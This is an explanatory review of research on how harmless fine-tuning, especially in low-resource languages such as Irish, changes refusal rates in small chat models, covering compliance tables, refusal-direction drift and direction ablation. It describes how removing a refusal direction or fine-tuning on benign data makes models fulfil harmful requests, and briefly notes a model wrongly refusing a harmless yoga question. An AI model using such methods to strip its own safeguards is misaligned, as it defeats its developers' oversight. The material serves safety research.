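# How training-data quality and low-resource languages affect refusals in fine-tuned models

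## What are fine-tuning, refusal and a low-resource language?

A chat model is a language model that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation. Nearly all chat models that companies release refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Developers train models to refuse, and later training can change this behaviour. Training a finished model to answer customers in Irish, for example, may change how often it refuses harmful requests, even if nothing in the new training text is about harm. The size and direction of the change vary with the language of that text. The reason is especially hard to identify for languages with little digital text, because the available text is often poor in quality as well as scarce.

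### How a chat model learns to refuse, and how fine-tuning changes it

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they take a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting what comes next in a passage. This model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to help anyone. In instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with good answers. They then train it to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety training. They do this either with written examples of refusals or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to produce answers like the ones those people prefer.

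In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of safety training on base models, using 10,000 prompts. Half were harmful, and each came with a detailed refusal. The other half only looked harmful, for instance because they contained an alarming keyword. The researchers included these so that the models would not start refusing innocent questions too.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to change what it does. Each example pairs a user's message *u* with a target answer *a*. Training looks for a change Δθ to the existing weights θ that makes the target answers more probable, which means making this sum as small as possible:

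−Σ log p(*a* | *u*; θ + Δθ)

The formula does not include refusals, so nothing in the procedure prevents a change to the weights that makes the target answers more likely but also weakens refusals.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices of rank r and α scales the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The low rank also limits the kinds of change that fine-tuning can make, which matters for refusals.

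### Counting refusals

Researchers measure refusal by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests and calculating the share it fulfils. This share is called the compliance rate or, in many papers, the attack success rate. A second language model usually judges the answers, since few teams can read thousands of them by hand.

Judging methods that share a name can differ in their details. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted towards what they called the harmfulness rate. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance. If a model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with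 garbled words, it has given no dangerous help, so a grader on the 1-to-5 scale should give it a low score. But the model hasn't refused either, so the answer may count as compliance under Ivanova's definition. It is therefore fair to compare rates before and after fine-tuning within one study, but often not to compare rates from different studies.

### The finding that harmless examples can weaken refusals

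This line of research stems from a 2023 experiment in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass each over Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Llama's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, or from 1 seriously harmful answer in 330 to 53. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another ordinary instruction set, had a somewhat smaller effect on both models.

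A hundred openly harmful examples did far more damage, taking the two models to 91.8% and 80.0%. But the Alpaca result was more unsettling for ordinary users, who had no reason to expect any damage. High learning rates and small batches generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes without deciding between them. New training may overwrite old training, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training a model to be more helpful makes it less harmless.

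Those models are old now, but the effect also appears in newer ones. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and its compliance rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Fine-tuning with LoRA on the same number of examples lowered the rate to 2.4%, but using 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%.

Full fine-tuning damaged more than the model's refusals. Its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, which is barely better than guessing. The LoRA model trained on 5,000 examples still scored 65.3%, so its 44.8% compliance rate is better evidence that fine-tuning can weaken refusals while leaving most of a model's knowledge intact.

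Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model can still detect a harmful request, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns detection into refusal. They copied the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusing words had outscored complying ones. This is limited evidence because the final layer feeds almost directly into the choice of word, so a big effect there is close to guaranteed. Better evidence is that the damage is easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals were enough to bring the compliance rate down to zero.

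The subject of the training examples also affects refusals. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA and got a compliance rate of 66.0% after training on school maths problems, 46.4% after programming tasks and 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA on the same maths set also weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. Harmless datasets evidently differ widely in how much they weaken refusals, so comparisons between languages should keep the subject matter the same.

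### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and few language tools, however many people speak it. The usual classification comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts the world's languages into six levels, from 0 to 5. The paper counts labelled datasets (text that people have annotated for some task) in two large catalogues, and uses the number of Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text.

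| Level | What exists in the language | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually nothing | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Irish, Zulu, Maltese | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
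| 4 | A great deal of unlabelled text, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's level. According to figures Ivanova compiled for her study of refusals, Tajik has 8.4 million native speakers and is at level 1. Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, has 1.1 million and is also at level 1. Belarusian has 5.1 million, fewer than Tajik, but is at level 3. Among bigger languages, Yoruba has 47 million speakers and is at level 2, while Polish has 40 million and is at level 4.

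Across many languages, the scale does partly reflect a language's number of speakers and official standing. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) redrew the scale and found that its levels line up clearly with the classes in Ethnologue, a reference catalogue that groups languages by population and institutional support. The scale is also crude, because it counts each dataset as one entry regardless of size. For a language model, the amount of the language in the pretraining data matters most. Developers mostly don't disclose that amount, so Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used the scale as a substitute when they compared fine-tuning in nine languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*.

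Researchers also use the label "low-resource" loosely. Ivanova applies it to Belarusian and ranks Belarusian below Thai, although her table puts both at level 3. Stating a language's level is clearer than using the label alone.

### Where the training text comes from

Ready-made fine-tuning datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly are in English. Producing a thousand good examples in Bashkir from scratch means finding and paying fluent writers, so most people machine-translate an English dataset or scrape whatever they can find on the web. Hawkins and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate 1,000 English examples into eight other languages, including Irish.

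Machine translation also needs data. Joshi and colleagues say a competitive system needs on the order of millions of examples, so translation tends to be weakest in the languages where people depend on it most. The output is also hard to check in these languages. Ivanova machine-translated her test requests into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. She is not a native speaker of any of the three, so she reviewed the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she is least confident in the Bashkir.

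The most common faults vary in how easy they are to catch. A translation may have the wrong meaning, so that a fluent answer no longer fits its question. Only someone who reads both languages will notice the error. A translation may also leave words untranslated. For example, one of Ivanova's Belarusian test requests keeps the English term "body shaming" in Cyrillic letters, followed by "or shame" in brackets. Scraped text brings whole passages in the wrong language, as well as boilerplate, meaning the menus, notices and other stock text that web pages repeat.

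These faults can make up a large share of a dataset. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) reports a manual audit of samples from several large web collections. In CCAligned, a collection of sentence pairs for training translation systems, an average of 31.42% of the content was not language and 9.44% was in the wrong language. In mC4, a collection of single-language text, an average of 15.98% of sentences were in the wrong language, and the share was over half for four of the 48 languages audited. Low-resource languages tended to have lower-quality data, but among languages with a moderate amount of data, quality varied too much to show a pattern.

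*MADLAD-400* (2023) reviewed 20 documents for each of 498 languages and found misrendered characters, pornography and boilerplate. For a significant fraction of the languages, most or all of the documents were religious. A model that has been trained on a language only through scripture has had little practice chatting about everyday topics such as recipes. Checking the text for errors would not reveal this gap, because the scripture itself is not an error.

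### Tokens, and why rare languages need more of them

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common way to build the vocabulary is to start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Frequent English words soon become single tokens, but words from a language that hardly occurs in that text don't, so the tokenizer splits them into several tokens.

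*The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer uses 1.22 tokens per word for English, 2.29 for the median African language in the comparison, and 10.87 for N'Ko, which has its own script. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) points out that, with a fixed training budget, a language at five tokens per word gets a fifth as much effective text as a language at one.

However, scarce text does not always explain a high token count. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* describes a tokenizer for English and Nepali that needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. Two rounds of adding Nepali text did not change that number, because a preliminary rule split words wherever it met something other than a letter. Nepali writes many of its vowels as marks attached to consonants, and the rule did not recognise those marks as letters, so it broke words apart at every vowel sign. Token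 counts can also depend on which script a language is written in. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Tamasheq, a Berber language, needs far fewer tokens in Latin letters than in its native Tifinagh.

Token counts do not explain everything that is different about a rare language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activity reflects its assistant role in different languages. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large public scrape of the web, still predicted this strength after controlling for tokens per character.

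Tokens also complicate perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Because the average runs over tokens, languages that a tokenizer cuts differently don't have comparable scores. Comparing one language before and after fine-tuning, on the same text with the same tokenizer, is safer. Even then a bad score has more than one possible source, since a model will predict a text poorly if it has seen little of the language and also if the text is garbled.

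Refusals in a low-resource language are hard to interpret for the same reason. Irish, the outlier in Hawkins and colleagues' work, is at level 2, and its fine-tuning examples were machine-translated. An unusual compliance rate could reflect errors in those examples, the model's limited exposure to Irish before fine-tuning, or the judge's misreading of the answers.

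## How do refusals change when the same harmless examples are taught in nine languages?

In a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six small chat models on the same harmless examples in nine languages and then counted refusals. The compliance rate more than doubled in some of the resulting models and fell by more than half in others. Fine-tuning in the same language could raise the rate in one model and lower it in another.

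### One set of examples, nine languages

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 examples in English, modeled on the Dolly dataset, and then translated them into the other eight languages. The researchers read through the examples to make sure that none touched on anything harmful or offensive. English, Chinese and Spanish are at resource level 5; Portuguese and Hindi are at level 4; Danish, Greek and Tagalog are at level 3; and Irish is at level 2.

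The nine versions cover the same subject matter because they use the same examples, but they differ in more than language. A reviewer noticed that the Hindi translation kept many English words, so the researchers gave Gemini a long instruction to use everyday Hindi and write even acronyms in Devanagari script. The other seven translations used a short generic instruction. The translations also vary in accuracy, and Irish is the worst. The same 1,000 examples take more tokens in some languages than in others.

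Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six small models: Google's Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Meta's Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). They chose small models because people can fine-tune them cheaply and run them on their own devices. They used LoRA to train each model in each of the nine languages, once for a single pass over the data (an epoch) and separately for three. They ran each setup with three random seeds, which change chance details of training such as the order of the examples. This produced 6 × 9 × 2 × 3 = 324 fine-tuned models. The six originals and 27 models trained under a milder setting bring the total to 357.

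LoRA multiplies its added matrices by a factor, α/r. Hawkins and colleagues set this factor to 8 in the main runs so that a small dataset would change the models noticeably. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, this gives an effective rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. They then checked some of the results with a milder setting of 2.

The researchers tested each model on SORRY-Bench, a published set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, both in English and in the language of its fine-tuning. They translated the requests with Google Translate because language models often refused to translate them. Native speakers then read all 440 requests in each language and rewrote any whose meaning had changed. A judge model marked every answer as compliant or not. For the local-language evaluation, the researchers first translated the answers back into English, which worked better for some languages than for others.

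### Compliance rose in some models and fell in others

Gemma-3-1B changed the most. After one pass over the examples, its compliance rate rose steeply, often doubling, in both English and local-language evaluations for every fine-tuning language except Irish. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance fell in both evaluations for every language except Chinese. The model had already complied with 83.2% of the English requests before fine-tuning, so its rate had far more room to fall than to rise, and some of the drop may have come from the model breaking down. Llama-3.2-1B complied more often in English after fine-tuning in any of the languages, but its local-language results were mixed.

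The larger models generally changed less, and not always in the same direction as the smaller model from the same family. Gemma-3-4B barely changed after English fine-tuning. After fine-tuning in other languages, it generally refused more harmful requests in English but complied much more often in the language it was trained on. When fine-tuned and tested in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests as before, which a developer testing only in English would have missed. Llama-3.2-3B complied with more harmful English requests whichever language it was fine-tuned in, but when it was tested in that same language, its compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

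Hawkins and colleagues give exact compliance rates for the smallest model in each family under both training settings. The table shows these rates as percentages, where "mild" means a factor of 2 and "strong" means a factor of 8.

| Model | Fine-tuned in | English: before | English: mild | English: strong | Local: before | Local: mild | Local: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
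| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
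| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Compliance shifted under the mild setting too, so the effect did not require the strong setting. But the language that looked worst depended on the setting, so a ranking of languages by risk holds only for a particular amount of training. Fine-tuning Gemma in Portuguese raised its English compliance more than fine-tuning it in English did under the strong setting, but less under the mild one. Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned and tested in Hindi, complied slightly more often than before fine-tuning under the mild setting and much less often under the strong one.

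Some of the smaller gaps in the table may be chance. With 440 requests, a compliance rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points in a single run. Averaging over three seeds reduces this error, but 44.1% and 44.8% are still effectively the same. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that harmless fine-tuning makes safety evaluations less consistent, which is another reason to be cautious about differences of a few points. Hawkins and colleagues picked Hindi and Portuguese for this check because those languages had the highest compliance rates in Gemma-3-1B, so the rows for that model show its extremes.

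Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) make a more general criticism in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They argue that researchers should tie fine-tuning to a specific capability goal, since otherwise the settings are arbitrary and the safety results are hard to interpret. In a multilingual study, that could mean training a model until it reaches the same standard in each language, because one pass over 1,000 examples may be plenty in Spanish but far too little in Tagalog.

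### Does fine-tuning in another language amplify the effect?

Hawkins and colleagues describe non-English fine-tuning as an amplifier. To compare languages, they divided each model's compliance rate after fine-tuning by its rate before. In two-thirds of cases, this ratio was higher for a model fine-tuned and tested in another language than for the same model fine-tuned and tested in English. But where English fine-tuning lowered compliance, mainly in the Qwen models, fine-tuning in other languages often lowered it further.

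Ratios can exaggerate this pattern, because the original models usually complied less often in other languages than in English. Gemma-3-1B's compliance in Hindi rose from 16.6% to 42.0%, or 2.5 times the original rate, while its compliance in English after English fine-tuning rose from 30.2% to 65.5%, or 2.2 times the original rate. But the increase in percentage points was smaller in Hindi (25.4) than in English (35.3), and the English-tuned model ended up fulfilling far more harmful requests. Portuguese is a more convincing case of amplification, because compliance rose more than in English by both measures (to 3.4 times the original rate, or by 42.6 points).

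Increasing training from one pass over the data to three made little difference to most English results, but it often lowered compliance with harmful requests in local-language evaluation. After five passes, which the researchers tried in only a few settings, compliance frequently dropped to zero. They attribute this to the models losing their abilities, since a model that can no longer produce a sensible answer can't fulfil a harmful request either.

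The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, in English and Hindi only and under the mild setting. The Qwen models again started with high compliance and became less compliant, by an amount that depended on the language. The Llama model again became more compliant in English, but this time English fine-tuning had a greater effect than Hindi fine-tuning. In Llama-3.2-1B, under the same setting, Hindi fine-tuning had raised English compliance by 8.5 points and English fine-tuning by only 0.5. So the differences between languages persist up to 14 billion parameters, but results from a small model don't predict which language will have more effect in a bigger one.

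General ability doesn't explain the changes either. Hawkins and colleagues tested every model on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of the MMLU knowledge test. Fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B with higher scores tended to comply more with harmful requests, while in Llama-3.2-1B compliance rose as scores fell. Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful requests rose sharply but its compliance with harmless ones hardly changed, so it had not simply become more likely to answer any request.

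### Higher-resource languages saw the greater rise

Hawkins and colleagues found some evidence that fine-tuning does less damage to a model's refusals when it is done in a language the model has seen little of, the opposite of what one might expect. They ranked the nine languages by resource level and by the ratio of compliance after fine-tuning to compliance before it. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, −1 that one reverses the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if resource level made no difference.

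| Model | Correlation, local-language evaluation | Correlation, English evaluation | p-value, local-language | p-value, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.702 | 0.574 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.225 | −0.113 | 0.560 | 0.772 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.840 | 0.156 | 0.005 | 0.689 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.615 | 0.240 | 0.078 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.451 | 0.399 | 0.224 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 | 0.563 | 0.426 | 0.114 |

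All six correlations in local-language evaluation are positive, so compliance tended to rise more in languages with more text. The correlation is weaker for the larger model in each family, and only those for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B are statistically significant (p < 0.05). None of the correlations in English evaluation is significant.

This evidence is weak. With twelve tests, a strict correction for multiple testing would require a p-value below about 0.004, and even the result for Llama-3.2-1B narrowly misses that threshold. Gemma-3-1B's correlation also depends heavily on Irish, the only language at level 2 and the only one without a steep rise in compliance. If Irish had the lowest ratio, the published coefficient implies a correlation of about 0.57 among the other eight languages, which is not significant. Still, the positive sign is some evidence against a simple rule that fine-tuning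 a model on a scarcer language always removes more refusals.

The resource scale is also only a stand-in for how much of a language a model has seen. Meta's description of Llama 3.2, in Hugging Face's *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024), lists eight officially supported languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Only four of these are in the study, although Hawkins and colleagues state that all three model families support all nine of the study's languages. Those four are the only languages in which Llama-3.2-3B's local compliance rose. Compliance did not rise in Chinese, which is at level 5 but isn't on Meta's list.

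The match could be a coincidence, since it involves only one model and was noticed after the results were known. Meta also trained the models on more languages than the eight it officially supports, so an unsupported language may still have been in the pretraining data. But official support may reflect how much instruction tuning or safety training a model has had in a language, which the resource scale doesn't measure.

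### What a refusal direction is

Compliance rates show that fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour, but not what has changed inside the model. To study the internal changes, Hawkins and colleagues used the refusal direction, which they call a safety direction. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers for every token the model processes. This list is the model's internal state at that layer and token, and can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

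Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that the difference between two average positions in this space largely controls refusal. They gave chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the internal states for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean state on harmful instructions − mean state on harmless instructions

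They did this at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction, which gave them many candidate directions for each model. They then tested what each candidate did. To remove a direction from an internal state x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. They kept the candidate direction that best prevented refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. This worked in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models fulfil many requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

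Hawkins and colleagues used a similar formula without that selection step. For layer ℓ they computed

v_ℓ = mean of h_ℓ(x) over harmful requests − mean of h_ℓ(x) over harmless requests

where h_ℓ(x) is the internal state at the last token of request x. They used 44 harmful requests, one for each SORRY-Bench topic, and 44 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The drift is the difference between the directions in the fine-tuned and the original model:

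Δv_ℓ = v_ℓ(fine-tuned) − v_ℓ(original)

To choose a layer, they compared the two directions at every tenth of the model's depth using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In most models, the similarity was at or near its lowest point by 80% of the way from input to output, so they measured drift there. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which data vary most, to reduce each drift vector to a point on a two-dimensional map. They measured how far the model had moved by the point's distance from the origin.

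### English moved the models furthest but changed compliance little

Fine-tuning in English moved the refusal direction furthest in five of the six models. Yet the English-tuned models often stayed closest to the original compliance rate on English prompts.

The direction of that change depended on the model. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B refused more at small distances, while their compliance was closer to the original rate at larger ones. Both Llama models showed the biggest rises in compliance at small distances and refused more at larger ones. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B showed no consistent relationship.

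Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small change disturbs, but does not fully reorganise, the part of the model that separates harmful from harmless requests. The model would then be uncertain about English requests, and its architecture would determine whether it tends to refuse or comply. This would explain why fine-tuning in the same language has opposite effects on different models. It is still a guess, because the researchers measured distances and compliance but not uncertainty.

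A simpler explanation for the large English distances is that the researchers measured them with English requests. English fine-tuning trains the model to respond to English text, so it should change the internal states for English requests more than Greek fine-tuning does. If so, the distance partly measures how closely the fine-tuning language matches the test language. Repeating the measurement with Greek requests would show whether the Greek-tuned models then move furthest.

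The comparison for each model also covers only nine languages, and additional seeds only repeat them. English is usually at the far end of the distance scale with a compliance rate near the original, so it can strongly affect the slope of any line fitted to the points. A correlation that depended on English would mainly show that English differs from the other eight languages, not that moving the refusal direction further restores a model's usual behaviour.

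The two-dimensional map captures only 65 to 78% of the variation. Distance from the origin also doesn't show which way a model has moved, so two models at the same distance may have changed in quite different ways. The English-tuned models consistently sit apart from the others on the map, while the Spanish and Portuguese ones are often close together.

Distances on the map also depend on where the origin is. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of the data first, which would put the origin at the average fine-tuned model instead of the original one. Because eight of the nine languages are not English, that average would lie nearer to the non-English models, and English could look distant for that reason alone. Hawkins and colleagues describe the distance as measured from the original model, so they may have avoided this problem, and someone could check their public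 code. Measuring the length of Δv_ℓ directly, without the map, would avoid the problem.

### Late layers also produce the output language

Measuring drift at 80% depth raises another question, because a model's late layers also help it write in a particular language. In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao studied how a model learns a new language layer by layer. They trained Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, on 52,000 Alpaca examples machine-translated into Javanese and Sundanese, two low-resource languages of Indonesia. In each run they trained only some layers and froze the rest. They started with the two layers nearest the input or the two nearest the output, and added two more with each new run.

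For translation of words into Javanese, training the last ten layers was enough for high accuracy, while training the first ten brought no gain. For translation out of Javanese, training the early layers mattered, and training the late layers did almost nothing until the trained layers extended to the front of the model. So the early layers learn to understand the new language, and the late layers learn to produce it.

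The middle layers needed little training for these tasks. Training only the first four and last four layers brought the model within 2 to 3% of full fine-tuning on the tests. When Salim and colleagues trained eight middle layers instead, the model translated words about as badly as an untrained one. They found the same pattern with LoRA, though their evidence comes mainly from one model and two related languages.

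In a 32-layer model, 80% depth is around layer 26, among the last ten layers. One might therefore suspect that Hawkins and colleagues' drift reflects a model learning to write Greek or Hindi more than a change in refusal. Subtraction removes much of this problem. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector c to the internal state for every request, pushing all answers towards Hindi. The new direction is then

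(mean harmful + c) − (mean harmless + c) = mean harmful − mean harmless

The c cancels, so the drift is zero. A language shift can affect the drift only if it differs between harmful and harmless requests, as it would if a model started answering harmless English questions in Hindi but still refused harmful ones in English. Hawkins and colleagues saw some English requests answered in the fine-tuning language, but only in a few evaluations. The large English distances also make this explanation less likely, since a model that already writes English well has no new language to learn.

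A change in how the model words its refusals would not cancel, because it affects harmful requests far more than harmless ones. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing one component of the refusal direction at a late layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT changed the model's refusals from first-person statements that it could not help to third-person warnings that the request was dangerous. So a refusal direction at a late layer can encode how the model refuses as well as whether it refuses. Fine-tuning could shift that direction by changing the model's style, with little effect on its compliance rate. English examples written in Gemini's style might well do this, which would fit the large English distances and the small changes in compliance.

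Arditi and colleagues excluded candidate directions too close to the output layer and tested how each of the others affected refusals. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) also describes choosing the direction whose removal reduces refusals the most, using a separate list of typical refusal words for each language. Hawkins and colleagues chose their layer because the direction changed most there. This is a reasonable way to find a large change, but that change may not affect refusals.

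### Does drift cause the loss of refusals?

An experiment that reduces drift in the refusal direction gives better evidence of its effects than a correlation does. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models on a mix of reasoning problems and general conversation. They measured drift by cosine similarity and found it in all three models, with the sharpest change during the first pass over the data. Drift was strong in the deeper layers of every model, but in Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers.

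They then added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ |r · x(now) − r · x(start)|

Here x is the internal state at a token of the target answer, r is the original refusal direction, and the sum runs over layers and tokens. The penalty grows as fine-tuning moves the internal states along the refusal direction, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ at 0.1 or 0.2, the internal states drifted less and the models lost fewer of their refusals, while still learning their tasks. With λ at 1 or 2, the models kept more of their refusals but learned less.

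Du and colleagues conclude that drift is one of the main reasons fine-tuning weakens refusals. In the Llama results of Hawkins and colleagues, however, the models that drifted least showed the biggest rises in compliance. The two findings may be compatible, because Du and colleagues compared models trained on the same data with and without a penalty, while Hawkins and colleagues compared models trained in different languages. More drift could weaken refusals within each language even if the languages that cause the most drift are not the ones that weaken refusals most.

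Their measures also differ. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the refusal direction, whereas the drift vector depends on it. If fine-tuning doubled the length of v_ℓ without turning it, the cosine would stay at 1, but the drift vector would be as long as the original direction. That change might even make it easier for the model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Du and colleagues' experiment doesn't prove that drift is the cause, either. The penalty restricts what the model can learn, so it may preserve refusals partly because the model changes less overall. Applying the same penalty to models fine-tuned in several languages would test Hawkins and colleagues' explanation more directly. The penalty should reduce compliance in every language if drift itself weakens refusals, but it should leave the Llama models' compliance high if small drifts disturb them.

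## What was unusual about the models fine-tuned on Irish?

Irish was the exception in several of Hawkins and colleagues' results. When they fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, its compliance rate rose steeply with every language except Irish. Irish was also the only language in which fine-tuning consistently changed how well the models predicted ordinary text, and the refusal directions of the Irish-tuned models drifted differently from those of the other models. The Irish training examples contained far more translation errors than the others, but the errors may not explain all of these differences. The models had probably also seen less Irish than any other language in the study, and the exception in compliance appeared in only one of the six models.

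### The exception in compliance appeared in one model

The table shows what happened to each model after one pass over the Irish examples.

| Model | Compliance with harmful requests after Irish fine-tuning | Did other languages have the same effect? | Irish perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | No steep rise in English or Irish | No, all eight others caused a steep rise | Fell |
| Gemma-3-4B | No exception reported for Irish | Non-English languages generally lowered it in English and raised it in the local language | Fell |
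| Llama-3.2-1B | Rose in English | Yes, all of them | Rose |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rose in English but not in Irish | Yes, in English all of them; Chinese, Danish, Greek and Tagalog also caused no local rise | Rose |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Fell in English and Irish | Yes, all except Chinese | Fell |
| Qwen3-4B | Tended to fall together with compliance with harmless requests | Yes, Portuguese and Spanish | Fell |

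Both Llama models complied with more harmful English requests after fine-tuning on Irish, so Irish training data can evidently weaken refusals. If errors in the Irish text protected refusals in general, they should have protected Llama's too. Any explanation of why Gemma-3-1B was an exception therefore has to involve something about that model as well as something about Irish.

An exception is also easiest to see in Gemma-3-1B. Fine-tuning on other languages often doubled its compliance rate, so a language with little effect stands out. The larger models' rates changed less, so a weak effect of Irish could go unnoticed among the other small changes.

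### Faulty Irish text still taught some models Irish

Hawkins and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text in its fine-tuning language, before and after fine-tuning. Only the models fine-tuned on Irish consistently differed in perplexity from the original models. Perplexity fell in the Gemma and Qwen models, which means they got better at predicting Irish, but it rose in the Llama models.

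The fall shows that a model can learn some of a language from faulty text, since an answer that doesn't fit its question may still contain correctly spelled words in the right order. The fall also rules out one simple explanation for the exception, that Gemma-3-1B kept refusing because the Irish examples had no effect on it.

Irish perplexity can change a lot even when the fine-tuning data is good. A model trained on little Irish has the most to gain from 1,000 examples. It also starts from a higher perplexity, so the same relative improvement is bigger in points. A 20% improvement lowers a perplexity of 200 by 40 points but a perplexity of 10 by only 2.

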